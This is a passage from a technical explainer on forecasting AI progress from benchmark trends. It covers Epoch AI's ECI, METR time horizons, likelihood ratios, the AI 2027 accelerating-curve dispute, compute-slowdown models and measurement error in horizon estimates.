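Epoch AI estimates the ECI from benchmark scores alone, so a timeline model has to relate the ECI to compute separately. The AI Futures Project uses a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. In August 2026 it fixed the line using a current ECI of 161 and a current growth rate of 15 points a year.

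The number of ECI points per order of magnitude depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, in the middle of the range from Sarma and colleagues, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude then corresponds to roughly 10 ECI points. With ten times the effective compute, a benchmark score of 20% would rise to about 36% if the slope is 0.08, and to 67% if the slope is 0.21.

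The link between effective compute and the ECI is partly true by definition. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same capability, which requires a capability scale such as the ECI. If a forecaster infers effective compute from the ECI and then uses it to predict the ECI, the prediction is circular. A forecaster can test the link only with a compute figure from another source, such as chip counts or spending.

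The link between training compute and benchmark scores has also changed over time. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The best score in April 2024 was 127.6, and at 8 points a year it would have reached about 145 by June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. If training compute kept growing at much the same rate, each tenfold increase raised the best score by nearly twice as many points as before.

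Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's study, the one based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A forecaster who applied the new overall pace to WeirdML would have overestimated progress on it.

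### How accurate the predictions have been

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested direct extrapolation on eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. When Owen predicted scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead, the average error was 18 percentage points on individual tasks but 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which averages many difficult tasks, so that sudden jumps and stalls on single tasks partly cancel out.

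This difference has a large effect on likelihood ratios. Suppose the predicted score is 65% on a fast compute path and 50% on a slow one, and the actual score is 65%. If errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 6 points means a standard deviation of about 7.5, and the result favours the fast path by about 7 to 1. With an average error of 18 points, the same result favours it by only about 1.2 to 1. So an unexpectedly good score on a single narrow task is usually weak evidence about compute, even when the forecast was reasonable.

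Ruan and colleagues reported better results. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves, and the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require many actions in sequence, from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This helps someone decide which tests to run on an existing system, but it doesn't help much with a system from 2029, because its scores on the simpler benchmarks are also unknown.

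Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the scaling pattern completely. A good fit on one benchmark may therefore not generalize to others.

Fitting existing scores well is also easier than forecasting new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores (R² = 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it predicted each system's scores using a capability estimate that already drew on that system's actual scores.

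Autumn 2026 was a small test of real forecasts. On 1 September, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting systems since the first reasoning models and published a 90% prediction interval for the next record at each date. The line rose by 14 points a year.

| Date | Trend | 90% interval | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2026 | 165.8 | 162.5–171.5 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
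| Mid-November 2026 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Astra's score was almost exactly on the line. Fable 5.2's score, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November, was at the very top of the interval. Some of its distance from the line may come from a change in the scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI had started estimating the index with a different statistical model earlier in November. A score of 174 under the new method may not be equivalent to 174 under the old one.

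It is reasonable to expect an error of a few points when forecasting a broad index a few months ahead, but much larger errors are common for a single benchmark several orders of magnitude of compute ahead. The September forecast also used only release dates, so it doesn't show how scores would change if compute growth slowed. Using a timeline model requires that information because the model's runs differ in compute growth.

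### From the training run to the published score

Even a perfect link between compute and capability would leave several gaps between a forecast and a published score.

Often nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into a system. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models than for open ones, especially recent closed models. If ECI rises by 10 points per order of magnitude of compute, a best outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three either way adds an uncertainty of about 5 points in each direction. The forecaster should average the likelihood over the plausible compute figures instead of picking the middle one.

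Reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot with little extra training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1, built from the same base model, less than four weeks later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. At 10 points per order of magnitude, a gain of 6.6 points would normally take four to five times as much effective compute. A timeline model can count the jump as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, but to forecast R1's score it would have had to predict that improvement in advance.

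A company can also raise a model's score without further training by using more computation on each answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the Pro version, which uses more computation on each question, scored 161.7 against 158.7. At 15 points a year, that three-point difference is more than two months of progress. Epoch AI takes a system's highest score across the available settings, so a forecaster should predict the score at maximum effort. A company's own chart might use a lower-effort setting.

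The delay between training and release can also bias a forecast. If a timeline model's runs give the date when training ends and the company takes three months to release the system, the score forecast for a given date will be almost 4 points too high. Some systems never reach outside testers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because the company hadn't released it publicly. They could test Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one index to a weaker model. Published scores can therefore understate the capabilities of a company's systems, so a low score is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks.

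Benchmarks also become less informative when they saturate, meaning that leading systems score close to the maximum. In the table above, an ECI of 169 implies 99.3% on ARC-AGI and an ECI of 176 implies 99.8%. That half-point gap is too small to distinguish fast from slow progress. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 172, the expected scores would be 35% and 70%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither can provide much information about better systems.

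High scores can distort the index. With a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% implies a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 33 points. Epoch AI's model can't use a score of exactly 100%, so it counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice of cut-off.

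Finally, public attention goes to the best score among many systems. As with a jump on any one of 20 benchmarks, a pass by any one of several systems is weaker evidence than a pass by a system named in advance. Real systems share methods and hardware, so their results are not independent, and this weakens the evidence less than it would if they were unrelated. If the forecaster fitted the trend to record-setting systems, as Epoch AI did, no correction is needed because the trend already describes the best score.

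### An example with the ECI

The AI Futures Project's values for August 2026, an ECI of 161 growing by 15 points a year, give an expected score of 176 a year later. Under the slower hypothesis, growth returns to 8 points a year, its pace before April 2024, and the expected score is 169. This example assumes that scores are normally distributed around each forecast with a standard deviation of 4 points. That figure is illustrative but plausible. Epoch AI's interval for 1 January 2027, four months after the forecast, is about 10 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3.

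The observation is that the best ECI score in August 2027 is at least 172.

- Fast growth: 172 is one standard deviation below 176, so the probability is 0.84.
- Slow growth: 172 is three quarters of a standard deviation above 169, so the probability is 0.23.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.84/0.23 ≈ 3.7 in favour of fast growth.

If the best score is below 172, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.77, and the evidence favours slow growth by about 5 to 1.

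The standard deviation matters a great deal:

| Standard deviation (ECI points) | Probability of at least 172, fast growth | Probability of at least 172, slow growth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 2.4 |

A forecaster who underestimates how much scores vary will therefore update far too much. Part of this variation comes from statistical error in the ECI estimate, which needs to be treated separately.

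If the forecaster learns the exact score, the likelihood ratio is instead the ratio of the two probability densities at that score. A score of 172 is slightly closer to 169 than to 176, so it favours *slow* growth, by about 1.2 to 1. A score of 174 favours fast growth by 1.9 to 1, and 176 by 4.6 to 1.

The likelihood ratio depends on the starting value as well as the growth rates. The record score rises in steps, and in August 2026 the latest record was two months old. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 164.5 in the middle of that month, 3.5 points above the AI Futures Project's starting value. Starting from 164.5 would raise the two forecasts to 179.5 and 172.5, and the probabilities of reaching 172 to 0.97 and 0.55. The ratio would then fall from 3.7 to 1.8.

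Claude Fable 5.2 passed 172 after only three months, when the example's expected scores were about 165 under fast growth and 163 under slow growth. Even with the full standard deviation of 4 points, the probability of a score of at least 174 was about 1% under fast growth and 0.3% under slow growth. The ratio of roughly 3.5 still favours fast growth. But because the score was so improbable under both hypotheses, the forecaster should suspect an assumption common to both, such as the low starting value, the unchanged scale or steady progress.

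All of these ratios compare two growth rates. The ratio between early and late arrival is usually closer to 1, as in the six-case example. The effect of slow ECI growth on the arrival date also depends on its cause. If effective compute is growing more slowly, a fixed compute threshold takes longer to reach, so arrival is later. If effective compute is growing as fast as before but each order of magnitude adds fewer ECI points, the arrival date is later in a model that defines its milestone by an ECI score but unchanged in one that uses a fixed threshold of effective compute.

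## Running task-horizon trends forward

Task-horizon extrapolation needs no compute figures. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

Suppose, for illustration, that the current 50% horizon is 16 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, the horizon doubles three times in a year, to 128 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, it doubles about 1.7 times, to about 52 hours.

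### From a trend line to a probability

Real results scatter around any trend line because some AI systems are unusually good at long tasks, companies release new systems at irregular intervals, and the measurements contain errors. Because growth multiplies the horizon, the scatter is easiest to describe as a normal distribution on the natural logarithm of the horizon. A standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale corresponds to a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. About two thirds of results would then fall between 78 and 211 hours on the 4-month trend, and between 32 and 87 hours on the 7-month trend.

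This is enough to calculate a probability for any horizon. The chance that the horizon will be at least 100 hours after a year is 69% on the fast trend and 10% on the slow one. A forecaster who finds the two trends equally plausible should put the chance at 39%.

The likelihood ratio depends on how far apart the predictions are relative to the scatter. After a year, the trends differ by about 1.3 doublings, or 0.89 on the natural-log scale, which is 1.8 standard deviations. When two normal distributions have the same width and their centres are *d* standard deviations apart, a result at the centre of one favours it by a factor of e^(d²/2). A result of 128 hours, the fast trend's central prediction, therefore favours that trend by about 5 to 1. A result of 82 hours is halfway between the trends on the log scale and favours neither. If the standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the 128-hour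 result would favour the fast trend by only 1.5 to 1.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a real example of such a forecast. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. On a natural-log scale, those percentiles imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.58, which includes both uncertainty about the growth rate and scatter.

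The next month, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On the log scale, that was already more than half the growth in Cotra's median forecast for the whole year. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned that the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide implies that measurement error alone produces more scatter than 0.5.

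Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The 4-month and 7-month trends differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year but by a factor of about 15 after three. A forecaster who waits will therefore get much better evidence about the growth rate, although if the fast trend holds, AI systems may have reached the milestone by then.

### Current estimates of the doubling time

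Doubling times of 4 and 7 months are close to the estimates for recent and long-run growth, respectively. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 196.5 days (6.5 months) since 2019 and 130.8 days (4.3 months) from 2023 onwards.

The example's evidence is weaker with METR's figures than with 4 and 7 months. After a year the predictions differ by 0.93 doublings, so a result on the faster trend favours that trend over the slower one by about 2.3 to 1.

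The recent doubling time is also less certain than the long-run one. METR's older, smaller set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023 onwards. Changing the tasks shortened that estimate by about a fifth but barely moved the estimate for the whole period. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested a different source of error, the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a fixed target horizon, that would move the date of reaching it by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

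Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without that assumption. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who estimated the doubling time while horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes would have predicted the next few doublings too early.

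A more immediate problem is observing the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could use them to reliably tell a horizon of 52 hours from one of 128, even though the difference would be informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

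### From a horizon to an arrival date

To turn a horizon trend into an arrival date, a forecaster must choose a target horizon, a reliability level and a shape for the curve. The target matters most if growth is steady. For the automated coder, the table below adds Kokotajlo's two extreme targets, one month and 100 years, to the earlier illustrative rise from 16 to 2,000 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
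|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 54 | 95 |

Suppose all six combinations are equally likely, and short means arrival within three years. Two of the three short combinations have fast growth, compared with one of the three long ones. A task horizon of 128 hours after a year favours fast growth by 5 to 1, but it favours short arrival by only about 1.6 to 1. Even a result that proved growth was fast would favour short arrival by only 2 to 1.

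Requiring higher reliability has much the same effect as raising the target horizon. An AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so a milestone that requires 80% reliability arrives later. If the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, for example, it would lag by 2.3 doublings, or 9 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so either can serve as evidence about the growth rate. Some jobs may need 99% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a horizon for that level because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

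METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they are probably longer than an experienced employee would need. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an engineer's ordinary work.

Extrapolated horizons may be much longer than those in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times those in OpenAI's work and 41 times those in Google's. Some of that gap could be extrapolation error. But if all of it is real and stays constant, it adds about five doublings to the target, or almost two years at the recent pace.

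Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be worse for the forecast. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If horizons in real work have a longer doubling time, a benchmark result that fits the fast trend is weak evidence about when the automated coder will arrive.

### Constant and accelerating growth

The shape of the curve can change the arrival date by years while barely affecting the next observation. Compare a constant doubling time of 5 months with a curve whose first doubling also takes 5 months but whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before. The second curve's doublings take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, and the time for *n* of them is:

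months = 5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

After a year, constant growth gives 2.4 doublings and accelerating growth gives 2.6. The difference of 0.2 doublings is 0.14 on the natural-log scale, which is less than a third of a standard deviation if the scatter is 0.5. A result exactly on the accelerating curve favours accelerating over constant growth by about 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

If the milestone is 15 doublings away, constant growth reaches it in 75 months and accelerating growth in 40. Fifteen doublings would take a horizon of 15 minutes to about four working years.

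A result on the accelerating curve has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 after 18 months. After two years the ratio is 6.7, because the curves are then 1.4 doublings apart. But the accelerating curve reaches the milestone only 16 months later, so the forecaster would have good evidence of acceleration for less than half of the available time.

Past data could in principle settle the question sooner. METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of AI systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date). That counts against sharp acceleration in those years, but a gentler acceleration could easily look exponential. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would enormously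 change the predicted ceiling.

The shorter doubling times since 2023 could reflect a steadily accelerating curve or a single change to a faster constant rate, perhaps from new training methods. In the following years, doubling times would keep shrinking under the first explanation but hold steady under the second, so the forecaster needs at least two successive measurements of the doubling time itself to distinguish them.

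### The argument over the AI 2027 curve

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave about 45% of its weight to a curve in which the task horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, the critic titotal objected that neither the data nor the accompanying arguments justified so much weight on such an unusual curve.

The curve raises some concern because its doublings shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them take a finite total time of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal cited a test in which someone reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most probable date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Beyond 45 months the formula gives complex numbers, so users of the curve should record the run as having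 passed the milestone instead of looking up a horizon.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With other assumptions about which measurements to trust, titotal could draw curves that put a superhuman coder less than a year away, ten years away, or never.

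The model's builders agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for theirs. Their case for acceleration is mainly conceptual, and Lifland now thinks the curve should have had *more* than 45% of the weight. He gives two arguments:

- An AI that is better than human programmers at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, horizon growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
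- Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend mostly on planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes, and an AI that has learned those skills can reuse them on almost any long project.

The first argument depends on what a horizon measures. titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd, because it seems to mean completing a task that would take a person forever. The builders instead define it relative to people, so an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can complete. An infinite horizon is possible on this definition, since an AI can be better than people at everything without being able to solve every problem. But the argument shows only that growth must accelerate eventually, not that it has already begun to accelerate or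 that 10% is a sensible rate.

The builders replied to the 15-nanosecond example that anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the first doubling time. They tie doubling time to AI capability, so a less capable AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. For example, if the horizon had been 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling would have taken 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, and every later date would have slipped by 5 months.

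If a new measurement puts the horizon one doubling below the curve, a forecaster who lowers the horizon to match but keeps the doubling time will not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite. A forecaster who moves back along the curve will delay that date by one doubling time. The second method seems right if the low result reflects less capable AI. If the result is only measurement error, neither adjustment is needed.

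titotal was clearly right about one thing. Running the model backwards gave AI research in 2022 a speed well below that of research with no AI help, which makes no sense. The builders traced this to a bug in how the model increased the speed of research over time. Fixing it moved the median for a superhuman coder nine months later. With other corrections and improvements, Lifland's median in the horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The corrected accelerating curve matched past horizons much better than before, but the builders admit that this was partly luck, because they had not checked the fit before publishing.

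### One parameter, two decades

The AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve in its next model and made the rate of acceleration an uncertain parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. The model multiplies the effective compute growth needed for one doubling of the horizon, measured in orders of magnitude, by this factor to get the growth needed for the next. A factor of 1 gives constant growth, below 1 gives acceleration, and above 1 gives a slowdown. The project chose a median of 0.92.

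Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler timelines model, found that changing this parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter well, since the time horizon is poorly defined. For that reason, he left time horizons out of his own model.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Its illustrative inputs are steady growth in effective compute, a first doubling that takes 5 months, and a milestone that is again 15 doublings away.

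| Difficulty growth factor | Doublings in the first year | Months to 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.61 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 2.49 | 54 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 75 |
| 1.05 | 2.32 | 108 |
| 1.10 | 2.26 | 159 |

The arrival dates in the top and bottom rows of the table are almost ten years apart, but with a starting horizon of 16 hours, the predictions for next year are 97 hours and 76 hours. With scatter of 0.5, a result exactly on the 0.90 curve would favour it over the 1.10 curve by only 1.12 to 1. A forecaster's arrival date therefore depends mostly on their prior for this factor, which a single year's horizon will hardly change.

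The trend so far may distinguish the two hypotheses even less well than the table suggests. Lifland suspects, from his own coding experience, that substantial acceleration will begin when horizons reach weeks or months, because longer projects involve much more planning and error correction. If he is right, horizons could have grown exactly exponentially from minutes to hours under either hypothesis, so that growth does not test whether they will accelerate later.

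### Horizons and computing power

A horizon trend doesn't identify the cause of the growth, so it can't show what would happen if that cause weakened. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that computing power causes the growth, and that horizon growth should be proportional to compute growth.

Their derivation starts from the assumption that the horizon depends only on effective compute. Let *s* be the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. All growth rates here are rates of change of logarithms. Then:

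horizon growth = s × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under a standard economic model of research, efficiency growth settles at a constant, *r*, times the growth of the compute available for experiments. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate as total research compute, the equation becomes:

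horizon growth = s × (1 + r) × compute growth

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since *r* is constant by assumption, *s* must have been constant too. If *s* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of 7 months will become 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. The combined exponent is 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so ten times as much research compute would eventually multiply the horizon by nearly 8. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute would multiply it by only about 3.

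Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *s* is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the log of the horizon. Correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute raised this to 95%, though the largest models still fell a little below the line. They describe the result as consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems fair because the test covered only two families and most of the horizon estimates were indirect.

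They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that horizon is further from its target when the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months two years from now. A target four doublings away takes 32 months instead of 28, a delay of 4 months. A target eight doublings away takes 88 months instead of 56, a delay of 32 months, because more than half of its doublings come after the change. If *s* falls as compute grows, as it may for the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delays are longer still. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late instead of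 two.

The weakest assumption is that experimental compute limits progress in algorithms and research labour does not. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more compute. Adding human labour to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation is based on OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, and AI labour can grow much faster.

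Evidence from November 2026 counts against the assumption. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI help. Cotra calculates that, if labour and experimental compute are about equally important, AI has to speed up researchers' work roughly four to nine times to double the overall rate of progress. If faster labour can double the rate of progress, labour must have been limiting it. The seven-year delay is therefore best read as a forecast for futures in which compute becomes the main constraint, not as a general correction to horizon trends.

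Runs with and without a slowdown in 2028 predict the same horizon for 2027, so that horizon cannot distinguish them, although their arrival dates may be years apart. Spending plans and chip orders are much better evidence. The horizon becomes informative only once compute growth has slowed. If the paper's theory then predicts that the doubling time will rise from 4 months to 8, and the scatter is 0.5, a horizon still on the old trend a year later would favour continued fast growth over the theory by almost 9 to 1.

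## Allowing for measurement error in the observation

Each run of a timeline model contains a true time horizon for the best AI system at the time, but the forecaster sees only METR's estimate, which is based on a limited set of tasks and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The likelihood must therefore be the probability that METR *publishes* a horizon of 12 hours, which can be very different from the probability that the true horizon is 12 hours.

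A simulation can produce a published figure in two steps. It first draws how far the real system is from the trend, and then how far the published figure is from the real system. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on the log scale, their variances add:

(total scatter)² = (trend scatter)² + (measurement error)²

### How noise weakens the ratio

Suppose two hypotheses predict results a distance *d* apart, with normal scatter of standard deviation *s* around each prediction. The height of a normal curve at a distance *x* from its centre is proportional to exp(−x²/2s²), where exp(y) means e to the power y. A result exactly on the first prediction is at distance 0 from it and at distance *d* from the second. The two heights are therefore in the proportion 1 to exp(−d²/2s²), and dividing gives:

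likelihood ratio = exp(d²/2s²)

After a year, the trends with doubling times of 4 and 7 months are 0.89 apart on the natural-log scale. The table assumes a trend scatter of 0.35, for illustration.

| Measurement error | Total scatter | Ratio for a result on the fast trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 25 |
| 0.36 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.61 | 0.7 | 2 |

Doubling the scatter reduces the ratio to its fourth root, so a ratio of 25 falls to a little over 2. For a result anywhere else, ln(ratio) = d × (result − midpoint)/s², where the midpoint is halfway between the two predictions.

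The last row is the realistic one for recent systems. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, is 2.52 wide on the natural log scale. A normal distribution's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 0.64.

The interval is also lopsided, extending from the estimate of 12 hours down by a factor of 2.3 and up by a factor of 5.5. The standard deviation is roughly 0.42 on the low side and 0.87 on the high side. Ignoring trend scatter, the estimate then favours a hypothesis that predicted 24 hours over one that predicted 6 hours by about 3 to 1, although both were off by a factor of two.

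If a forecaster estimated the scatter from how far past published horizons fell from their trend line, the estimate already includes measurement error, and adding it again would count it twice. But the older figures were more precise than the recent ones, so the past scatter is probably smaller than the scatter to expect for a new system.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's task set as of early 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed a task. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

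success probability = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and β is a slope. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. Even the longest tasks in the set would not have been very hard for Opus 4.6, so the data barely constrain the lower end of its curve.

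The interval comes from a bootstrap. Each round creates a new data set by randomly drawing task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, with repeats allowed. The curve is then fitted again to give a new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. It shows how much the estimated horizon would change with a different sample of similar tasks, but does not account for possible errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

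Narrowing the interval would require more tasks, because extra attempts at the same task don't help much. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all fails. Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% were. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

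### Errors outside the interval

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, recalculated the horizons under other reasonable assumptions. It used Opus 4.6 as the main example because that model was closest to the edge of the task set. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's interval covers this source.

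| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower | Up to twice as long |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower | About a quarter lower |
| Correcting for noisy human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower | Perhaps 10–20% higher |

The curve shape matters because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts near-certain success on the short ones, so a few failures on short tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A forecaster who treated the 50% horizon as a plain measure of ability would have updated in the wrong direction.

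About 15% of the tasks are public, so a system could have seen them in training. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most other systems' horizons change by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimated horizon, which seems likely given how well the system does on similar tasks elsewhere.

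The third row is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is shaky, and Barry can't rule out any correction from 0 to 60%. Capping every task at 8 hours lowers recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

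Some corrections raise the estimate. METR discards the times of people who failed a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% horizon is too low or too high. Barry's corrections for curve shape and noise would raise it. But Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR overstates it roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

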